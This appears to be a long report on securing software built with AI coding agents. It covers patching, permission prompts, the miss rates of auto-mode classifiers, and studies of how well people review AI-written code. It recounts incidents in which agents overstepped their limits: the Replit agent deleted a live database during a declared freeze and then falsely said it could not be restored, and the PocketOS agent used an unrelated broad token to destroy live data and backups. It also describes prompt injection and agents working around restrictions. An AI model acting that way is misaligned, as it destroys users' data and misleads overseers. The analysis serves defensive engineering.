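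An agent might still produce a good list of likely attackers when asked for a threat model, since Sun and colleagues' agents overlooked flaws while writing code but recognised them on request. A company could have an agent draft the model, then ask the people who run the warehouse, the finance team and the courier contract what is missing. They would still have to decide how far to trust each party.

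### Packages, credentials and untrusted text

A coding agent also belongs in the threat model, because it often runs with a developer's full permissions and takes in material from people unknown to the company. OWASP's guidance covers several risks that companies can reduce with ordinary controls.

Programs rely on packages, which are pieces of code that other people publish. AI models sometimes recommend packages under invented names, and an attacker may have published harmful code under one of those names. A rule in CI can block packages less than, say, 30 days old, or restrict agents to a company-approved list. Other automatic checks can reject versions with known vulnerabilities. Once these rules exist, the company needs an expert mainly to decide which packages to approve and when to make an exception.

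Credentials are the passwords and keys that let software into other systems. An agent may send the contents of nearby files to the company that runs the model, so credentials such as production passwords shouldn't be kept in the project folder. Listing a file in .gitignore keeps it out of the repository's history, but an agent can still read it, which developers sometimes overlook. OWASP recommends keeping credentials in a separate store and using temporary ones that work only for the current task.

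Untrusted text is harder to deal with because agents read bug reports, web pages, error messages and documentation, and may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in them. Filters can catch some of these instructions, but it is safer to assume one will get through and limit what the agent could then do. A company can run the agent in an isolated environment, restrict its network access, and keep deployment keys away from any agent that reads pull requests from outsiders. OWASP also recommends that a person approve changes to the agent's standing instructions, because a harmful line there would affect every later task. If people read them, permission prompts add some protection while the agent works.

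### Ranking a flood of findings

Better tools have made flaws easier to find, so the shortage is now of people to deal with them. The radare2 project has over a million lines of code and one main maintainer, who works on it as a hobby. Its policy is to fix known vulnerabilities within 24 hours, which was impossible when it had 372 to fix at once.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings in early November, of which projects had fixed 217. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, and its count is incomplete. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German news site, points out that the ledger covers only open-source projects and omits what partners such as Microsoft repair in their own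 software. According to pancake, Firefox 150 alone contained 271 fixes for Mythos findings, more than all the fixes in the ledger. Even so, a project with few maintainers can't keep up with the findings.

Most flaws never lead to a known attack. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites VulnCheck's count of 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities for the year, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. A company that repaired its flaws in order of discovery would spend nearly all its time on flaws with no known attack. But nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, and the share they exploit will grow as they use AI to work faster.

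Models can help rank flaws. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious one, which showed them which minor ones to fix first. A general severity score is only a starting point, because the danger depends on where the software runs. A fault in a component that opens pictures is urgent on the shop's public returns page, where anyone can upload a photo, but much less so in a tool that the marketing team uses on its own product photos. An agent with an accurate map of the company's systems could make that distinction, but many companies don't have such a map.

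Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability also depends partly on whom the project trusts. Curl's maintainers declined to treat 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. A real bug may not be a security problem if, for example, only an administrator with full control of the machine could trigger it.

### Patching without breaking the service

A patch can cause an outage, especially when a company installs it in a hurry. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that organisations are racing to repair flaws found by AI before criminals can use them. AI had recently helped to find widespread vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and the urgent updates caused some outages and delays. On 17 November 2026, an internal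 network at the US National Security Agency went down. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the PHP patching, after which some systems did "not come back up" as expected.

AI should not be blamed for all of that month's failures. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer and said AI had not caused it. The government and the affected companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected. The link to patching rests on Clayton's statement about one network and the opinions of officials and security specialists.

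The number of patches has risen. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the Reuters report. One security executive said that companies install emergency patches within hours, often without full testing, even though the patches change components that everything else depends on. A former White House adviser quoted in the report thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers, so the disruption may be worthwhile.

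Agents can do much of this work by writing the patch, running the tests and comparing the system's behaviour before and after. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI isn't yet as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. Even when a patch is perfect, a company has to choose when to install it. Waiting for full tests gives attackers longer to get in, but if the shop installs the patch on the Friday before its biggest sale, a mistake could stop orders for the whole weekend. Someone has to know about the sale and the old warehouse program that needs the component's previous version.

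### Accepting what remains

Some flaws will stay unpatched for a while, and the company has to decide whether to keep running the affected feature. Suppose the shop can't patch its picture component for two weeks. Switching off photo uploads for that time would cost £30,000 in lost sales, while a break-in would cost £500,000. The two options cost the same if the chance of a break-in is 6%. At 2%, the expected loss from a break-in is £10,000, so the shop would do better to leave uploads on. At 10%, the expected loss is £50,000, so it should switch them off.

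An agent can do this calculation and gather evidence for the probability, perhaps better than the security team could. But nobody can reliably tell whether the probability is 2% or 10% for a flaw discovered yesterday. The £500,000 also covers only the shop's losses, not the harm to customers whose addresses leaked. Managers have to decide how much weight to give those customers, and whoever has the authority to accept the risk should know that they have accepted it.

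## Agents that act on live systems

A company can check code that an agent proposes before it affects customers, but a command that an agent runs on a live system takes effect immediately. Suppose the online shop finds about 200 test orders mixed in with real ones in its live database and asks an agent to remove them. The agent could write a clean-up program and open a pull request, which would give tests and reviewers a chance to find a mistake. But if it has the database password, it can delete the orders itself in under a second, and any review comes afterwards.

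Mistakes in live data are also harder to undo than mistakes in code. A repository keeps every earlier version of the code, whereas a database usually keeps only the current values unless somebody has set up backups. The text of a command may not show what it will do, because a setting in another file may determine whether a deletion reaches a test copy, where it is harmless, or the live database, where it is serious.

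### Reversibility and reach

The danger of an action depends mainly on whether somebody can undo it and how many people or systems it affects. The table shows examples from the shop.

| Action | Can somebody undo it? | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Read a log | Nothing changes, though the agent may see customers' details | The agent's session |
| Edit a file in the agent's copy of the code | Yes, in seconds | One copy of the code |
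| Restart a live service | It comes back, but some orders may fail meanwhile | Everyone using it at that moment |
| Change live prices | Yes, but not the orders already placed | Customers who buy before the correction |
| Email every customer | No | Every customer |
| Delete the live database, with separate backups | Mostly, except for data newer than the last backup | The whole business |
| Delete the live database and its backups | Only if the hosting company has another copy | The whole business |

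Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a similar scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10 because nobody can undo a leak. Reading a file is therefore safe only if the agent can't send the contents elsewhere.

A company can also change where an action belongs in the table. If its hosting service keeps deleted databases for a week, the company may be able to recover its records within an hour of an accidental deletion instead of losing them.

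### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a service for creating and running software. Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr.

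The agent had permission to change live data because the app used one database for both development and real use, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The freeze was only an instruction in the chat, and Replit had no way to enforce it. Lemkin repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but the agent still made changes. Nobody had a chance to refuse the deletion, but an engineer who checked the setup on the first day could have insisted on separate databases.

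The agent told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but the restore function worked when he tried it (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database*, 2025). The agent also explained the deletion by saying it had "panicked". News reports quoted this widely, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because the agent wrote it after the event and was wrong about the restore function.

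Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised separate databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database, though for most apps it can read a copy of the live data. When the app's owner publishes a new version, Replit flags database changes that could remove data, lets the owner test them on a copy, and applies them only after the owner approves.

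### Amazon, Kiro and the disputed sign-off rule

Accounts conflict about the best-known incident at a large company. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Unnamed employees told the newspaper that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (Hart, 2026) reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

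Amazon replied that "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, caused the outage, and that a person or any other tool could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment.

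The two accounts are mostly compatible. A misconfigured role explains why the agent was able to delete a live environment, but not why it did so. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that review by a second person was one of the missing safeguards. A reviewer would probably have asked why the deletion was necessary.

Another dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site. According to Fortune (2026), Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote in an email that more senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon then said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false, so it is unclear whether the rule took effect. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted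 changes" as a factor in the incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them.

Amazon says that only one of these incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Having a person review the advice before acting didn't help, presumably because the engineer didn't know the wiki was wrong. Requiring a senior engineer's approval would have helped only if that engineer knew the advice was wrong. A rule for "AI-assisted" changes also becomes hard to apply once engineers use AI for nearly everything. Peer review of production access avoids that problem because it applies to every change, whether a person or a tool makes it.

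### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software used by many car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported that on 24 April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single request. Within nine seconds, that request had deleted the live database and all the backups Crane could see.

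Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. He says Railway didn't warn him and offered no narrower tokens. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which the agent used, deleted the volume immediately.

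The agent ran a destructive command without being asked to, which Crane's project rules prohibited. Nobody saw the request before it went out. Even if the agent had asked for permission, a busy developer could easily have assumed that the volume belonged to staging, because the request identified it only by a string of letters and digits. The agent would have had to say that the volume held live bookings for the question to be useful.

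The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware, and now delays deletions through either route by 48 hours. This delay would have prevented nearly all of the damage, even with the same agent and token.

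### Why people approve almost everything

The obvious safeguard is to make the agent ask before it acts. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default prompted the user for approval before it ran a command or edited a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August they approved 97%.

Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether they were, Anthropic had a research vendor give coding tasks to 1,053 paid testers and replace one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

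The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers guarding a real database may do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing the prompts with an automatic system. But a lack of personal stakes doesn't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. One would expect such a decline when people answer the same question dozens of times and the right answer is nearly always yes.

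Users pay more attention to the plans Claude presents for approval than to individual permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans and 3% of the prompts. A plan states what the agent intends to do and why, and it arrives once, before the work starts, while a prompt may show only a line of code in the middle of a task. Many users avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

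### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses a second model, a classifier, to judge the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit code inside the project without this check. For most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's past and proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged cases. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

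Anthropic has published error rates from several tests.

| What Anthropic tested | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from its employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data outside | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |

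The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary work, because it comes from real mistakes by an agent trying to help. It is also the least certain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The first three results date from March 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. When the safety company Apollo Research then tested it with invented attacks, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

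In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that a person had approved. People blocked only six that the classifier had let through, so using both would have stopped 943. On that evidence, a person who answers every prompt adds almost nothing to the classifier.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions that would each need permission, and ten are dangerous. At the testers' rate, a person would answer 10,000 prompts and stop one or two of the dangerous actions. At the March rates, the classifier would stop about eight. It would also block 40 harmless actions, but the agent could work around most of those blocks without help. These estimates are rough and use rates from different tests, so the size of the gap matters more than the exact numbers.

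In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Only the user knows how much a vague request was meant to cover, so some of these errors may persist as models improve. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of such ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because auto mode didn't check file edits.

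Auto mode is now the default on most of Anthropic's plans, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice seems right, provided the reviews are careful and infrequent enough that people don't start approving changes by habit, as they did with permission prompts.

### Barriers that don't depend on judgement

Prompts and classifiers work only if somebody or something recognises a bad action in time. Other safeguards limit what a bad action can do, even when nobody recognises it. These limits matter because an agent may treat an obstacle as a problem to solve. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude often worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

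An isolated environment keeps the agent away from live systems, so it can delete its own test database without affecting a customer. But somebody has to maintain the environment by configuring each new tool, and tasks that need the network or the developer's own machine break the isolation.

Narrow credentials limit the damage an agent can do when it reaches a live system. Railway's tokens can cover a whole account, a workspace, a single project or one environment within a project. If PocketOS had stored only a token for its staging environment, the agent's request to delete the live volume should have failed. A company also has to keep broader tokens out of the agent's reach. The agent at PocketOS found one in a file unrelated to its task.

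A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Before deleting the shop's test orders, the agent could count the orders its command would remove. If the count is 212, the employee can probably approve the deletion. If it is 48,000, the employee can tell that the command is wrong without reading the code.

Dry runs help only if somebody checks the right one. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes losing a course platform's data in February 2026. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a state file. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing system as missing and began to build a new one. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process.

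Grigorev then asked the agent to remove the duplicates and gave it the old state file for comparison. The agent loaded the file, which listed the live platform, and proposed to destroy everything Terraform had created. Grigorev thought the proposal sounded logical. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of coursework, and its automatic backups. AWS restored the data 24 hours later from a copy that Grigorev couldn't see. A dry run of the deletion would have listed the live database. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

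Delayed deletion is the simplest of these barriers. The system hides the data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period, which is 48 hours at Railway and seven days for a production database at Replit. Somebody still has to notice the loss within that period. The shop would notice missing orders within minutes, but it might not notice missing 2019 invoices until the next audit. It needs backups of those invoices, stored separately where the agent's credentials can't reach them, and it needs to test that the backups work. Grigorev's system now does this every night by restoring the latest backup and running a query on it.

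### Does AI cause more outages?

These incidents show what can go wrong, but not how often. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), on the software management site LeadDev, reports a survey sponsored by Undo, the debugging company behind the survey that InfoQ covered. The survey was conducted in July and August 2026 among 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, mission-critical software. In LeadDev's paraphrase of the question, 81% said that over the previous half-year their organisation had suffered an outage or other incident in production "linked to its use of AI-coding tools".

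The question was only about a link to AI, which is weaker than the headline's claim that AI code causes outages. A link could mean that an agent deleted a database, that an engineer followed bad advice, or that some of the faulty code came from AI. The question also covers incidents of any size and includes no comparison with incidents that didn't involve AI.

A figure like 81% could arise even if AI made no difference to reliability. Suppose a company has 12 incidents in six months, AI contributed to 13% of its changes, and those changes are as risky as the others. The chance that at least one incident involves an AI-assisted change is 1 − 0.87¹², or about 81%. Large companies may well have more than 12 incidents, and many use AI for far more than 13% of their changes.

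None of this shows that AI-assisted changes are safe. Barnett found that agents' merged changes were more likely to need a later fix, so some extra risk is plausible. To measure it, a company would have to compare incidents per change with and without AI, for similar kinds of change.

The outages of November 2026, which hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. People also speculated about AI's role, but officials and the companies did not attribute the outages to AI agents. The rush to patch flaws that AI had found is a different problem from an agent running a destructive command.

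### Which actions need a person's approval

A company should require approval for actions it can't make reversible. These include sending money or messages to customers, publishing private data, and permanently erasing records or backups. Changes to the structure of a live database also need approval if they could discard data. Approval is also sensible before an agent weakens a safeguard, such as by switching off deletion protection or giving itself wider access, because every later action depends on that safeguard.

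For most other actions, limiting the harm an agent can do is better than requiring a person's approval. An agent can work freely in a test environment, read logs with customers' details removed, and delete data that the company can restore. Waiting for a person can also make a problem worse. If the shop's checkout fails at three in the morning, an agent that can restart the service or return to the previous version may prevent hours of lost sales. The shop can authorise those two actions in advance and leave everything else for the engineer on call.

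This arrangement still depends on experts, but they do most of their work before the agent starts. Someone has to discover that development and production share a database, or that a token for web addresses can also delete volumes. Agents can help search for such problems, and an engineer can fix each one once instead of watching for it in every session.

The few approvals that remain should go to somebody who knows the system, and each request should describe the consequences. That person has a real chance to refuse if the request reads "Permanently delete 48,000 live orders and their only backup" rather than showing only a volume number and an "approve" button.

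## How well people check AI-written code, and what weakens them

A person can refuse to delete 48,000 orders when the number is in the request, but faults in code are seldom that visible. The case for human review assumes that a skilled person who looks for these faults will find them. Two experiments from 2026 tested this assumption by showing people work that contained known faults and counting how many they caught.

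### How many faults people catch

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 Python users work with a coding agent to build small functions, such as one that adds up a customer's charges and refunds. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed the supplied checks in two, and in the other two passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements, which the researchers called a silent defect. They had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing over the code, participants could read it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

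Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people caught code that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but only one of 12 caught code that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Participants' confidence hardly varied, and in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

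Few of them had skipped checking. The table shows how far they got.

| Step | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the supplied one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this sequence. Most failures happened early in the sequence, when people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code. Neither step is likely to reveal that the code ignores a refund, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. People who thought of a risk specific to the task usually exposed the defect, so knowing what to test seems to matter more than being willing to test.

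More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The participants were not experts protecting their own systems, and one said the tasks "felt low stakes". Senior engineers would probably do better on code they know. But the functions were short, and half of the solutions that passed the checks were wrong. Real reviewers read longer changes with far fewer faults, and it is hard to stay alert for something rare.

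In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested how well programmers check AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. They showed 86 Python programmers ten assertions each, with the function and its description, and asked whether each assertion was right. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, roughly 4 out of 5.

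One example from the paper shows how a wrong assertion can look right. A function is supposed to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The assertion skips every pair with equal values, when it should only skip comparing a list entry with itself. If the only close pair is two 5s, the function correctly returns true but the assertion fails.

Suppose 10 of every 100 assertions are wrong. A reviewer as accurate as the programmers would accept about 67 of the 90 correct ones and five of the 10 wrong ones. The share of wrong assertions among those accepted would be 7%, down only slightly from 10%, and the reviewer would have rejected about 23 correct ones.

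The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models should write fewer wrong ones, but people wouldn't necessarily catch more of those that remain. The result is a problem for one developer's suggestion, made in an interview with Dhanorkar and colleagues, that people could review the tests and leave the code to AI. Tests are shorter than code, but somebody still has to notice when one is wrong.

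### Too much to read

Reviewers often lack the time to think of a test that would expose a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the figures don't prove that slower reading finds more faults. They do suggest that checking and fixing a single short function takes roughly ten minutes.

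Agents produce much more than that. Ferris and Bonilla cite a practitioner whose weekly commits grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. Assuming a careful reader covers 400 lines an hour, another person would need 25 to 50 hours to read one week of that output.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so they read summaries and dashboards instead of the work itself.

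Developers did more checking in an older trial by METR, from early 2025. In it, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent roughly 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

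The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR's follow-up pointed towards a speed-up, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which biased the selection of people and tasks. In February 2026 METR announced that it would change the experiment. The original trial is still useful because it showed a gap between how long developers thought their work took and how long it actually took. Like the confident participants who missed silent defects, these developers were poor judges of how their own work with AI had gone.

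### Trust that grows with good results

A reviewer who has approved 50 good changes has some reason to expect the next one to be good. Checking less may then be sensible, or it may be habituation, where people stop responding to something because they have seen it so often.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for habituation in 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests from about seven months of 2025. The reviews came from 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the reviewers who became more approving tended to be the ones who commented less.

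Agents' changes did not get smaller over the period. The approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation under a growing workload fits the pattern better than well-founded trust.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. All the agents received updates during 2025, and the people directing them were learning too. If the code improved, reviewers would approve more of it and find less to comment on, which is what Yu and colleagues observed. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, but each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are difficult to separate. The median time from opening a pull request to its review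 also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably more because pull requests waited longer than because reviewers spent longer reading them.

A later study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), tested whether the wording of reviews could give early warning of habituation. The results were mixed. Approval rates changed first, and any change in wording varied between reviewers. Managers who rely on the wording of reviews may therefore notice habituation late.

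Experiments with planted faults can measure how well people check code, regardless of whether the AI's code has improved. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. A single good result may have been enough to relax people who had just seen the agent fail. However, the group with the correct task in between had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

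### Judging the explanation instead of the code

Agents also explain their work, and an explanation is easier to read than a diff. Kaufman and Murali attached comments to some assertions and found that the comments did not help overall. When a comment described the assertion inaccurately, the odds of a correct judgement were 42% lower than with an accurate comment. People were also more confident with an inaccurate comment than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5), apparently because the comment sounded plausible.

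The risk is greater when people must choose between defensible options than when they are looking for a fault. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make several decisions with two defensible answers, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. The researchers randomly chose which answer the agent would favour and did not tell the analysts. The analysts chose the answer the agent favoured 86% of the time.

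Agreement by chance would have been about 50%. If analysts followed the agent on some decisions and made the rest independently, with even odds of agreeing, the agent determined about 72% of all decisions. Few analysts seem to have noticed its influence. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that only 15% of the reasons they gave mentioned the agent. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) reports that about half of those surveyed later rated the final recommendation as more their own idea than the AI's.

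The task was data analysis, not code review, and following the agent was not a mistake, because both answers were reasonable. The researchers had also told the agent to stay honest and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other answer. An analyst with no strong view loses little by accepting a reasonable suggestion. But the result matters for the decisions companies most want people to make. If an agent sends a manager three possible refund rules and recommends one, the manager may approve it believing the choice was their own. Over hundreds of such decisions, the options the model tends to recommend could become the company's policy.

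One possible remedy is to give reviewers more than a summary. An agent's working record lists its messages, searches, edits, failed attempts and test results, so a reviewer can see what the agent tried and assumed. Luo and colleagues tested in November 2026 whether this record improves review. Their reviewers were AI agents, so the experiment doesn't show how the record would affect human reviewers.

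With the diff and the repository alone, the AI reviewers recovered 23.0% of the reference comments. The full record raised that to only 25.9%, and it helped in only four of six combinations of coding agent and review tool. Selecting and organising the record worked better, with a version based on the agent's messages reaching 29.0% and a map that linked points in the record to evidence reaching 30.4%.

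The record helped most visibly when a reviewer tested the agent's statements. In one case, an agent was adding a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects. It recorded that developers' own conversion functions would still work. The reviewer tested this with a function that always returned 999. The new code returned 1, which showed that it had bypassed the function.

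A person could use a record in the same way, but given how people responded to inaccurate comments, many might read the agent's confident note and move on. A full record would also give reviewers more to read. A company that shows them any of it could sensibly start with a short list of assumptions the agent didn't test.

### How understanding fades

Besides the immediate failure of missing a fault, people can gradually lose their understanding of a system until nobody knows it well enough to say what would count as a fault.

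*Programming as Theory Building*, a 1985 essay by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' theory of the program rather than its code. By theory, Naur meant their knowledge of how the program relates to the world, why each part is the way it is, and how to adapt it to a new demand. In one case, a group that had written a compiler handed it to another group to extend. The new group had the full code, the documentation and access to advice, but still proposed patches that ignored what the existing design could do. The original programmers saw the problem at once. Naur concluded that documents can't fully convey the theory, and that a program in effect dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up.

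On this view, a programmer builds the theory by working on the program, so it matters whether people still build it when an agent writes the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to make a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code. Others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students did not know they would be tested afterwards.

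Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but then scored much lower on 12 questions about their own code, such as what a function was for or what would happen if a line changed. In the last part of the study, everyone had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent group's advantage largely disappeared because they had better code to start from but understood it less. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

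Students with stronger backgrounds did better on the first task when they worked without the agent. With the agent, weak and strong students produced equally good websites, but the stronger students still understood their code better. A manager who looks only at finished work therefore couldn't tell which employee would be able to review the next change.

The students were working for extra course credit, and the agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model. They also answered most of the questions without seeing their code, so the study measured what they knew from memory over about two hours. At work, they could look at the code or ask an AI to explain it.

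Professional developers show a similar effect when they learn something new. Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised trial with 52 developers who had to use an unfamiliar code library. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that access to AI lowered their comprehension scores, except among those who used it for explanations instead of having it do the work. A software blog, tianpan.co (2026), reports that scores fell by 17%, most sharply in debugging, with no gain in speed. Companies need their experts to debug when an agent can't repair its own mistake.

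### Does anybody need to understand the whole codebase?

By contrast, InfoQ reports that the Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase and doesn't think anyone needs to. Engineers can ask Claude about whichever part they are working on. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* likewise says that engineers who wanted to understand some code used to find the person who wrote it, but now ask Claude first.

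The team still sees some value in understanding the code. Wang lists finding faults and building shared knowledge of the codebase as the two jobs of code review. Long before AI, large programs were too big for any one person to have a "complete" understanding of them, and engineers have always relied on colleagues, documents and searches for the parts they didn't know.

Published replies are mostly blog posts without measurements. In *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, the anonymous blogger claudenews (2026) accepts that teams can usually manage with partial knowledge, but says it is a much stronger claim that nobody needs to know more. The blogger also asks how anyone would notice a wrong explanation if Claude wrote both the code and the explanation. paddo agrees with most of the team's process, and the main objection is that every AI reviewer in it is Claude. In most of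 paddo's own repositories, paddo is the only person who checks the code.

The team's falling revert rate is evidence that it can work this way, at least for a while, but the figure covers only four months. A team can rely for some time on what its members learned earlier, and a lack of understanding may do no visible harm until someone needs to redesign the system or diagnose an unfamiliar failure.

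Naur's compiler case is a more serious objection than any of the blog posts, because the group that failed had all the documents and could ask questions. Today's agents sometimes fail in a similar way. In the study by Ma and colleagues, agents opened their own earlier code and then wrote the same logic again. But Naur was writing about people, who could read only so much, whereas an agent can reread an entire module before every change, and better models may learn to recognise a design from its code. No study has yet compared teams whose members understand their system with teams that rely on an agent's understanding of it.

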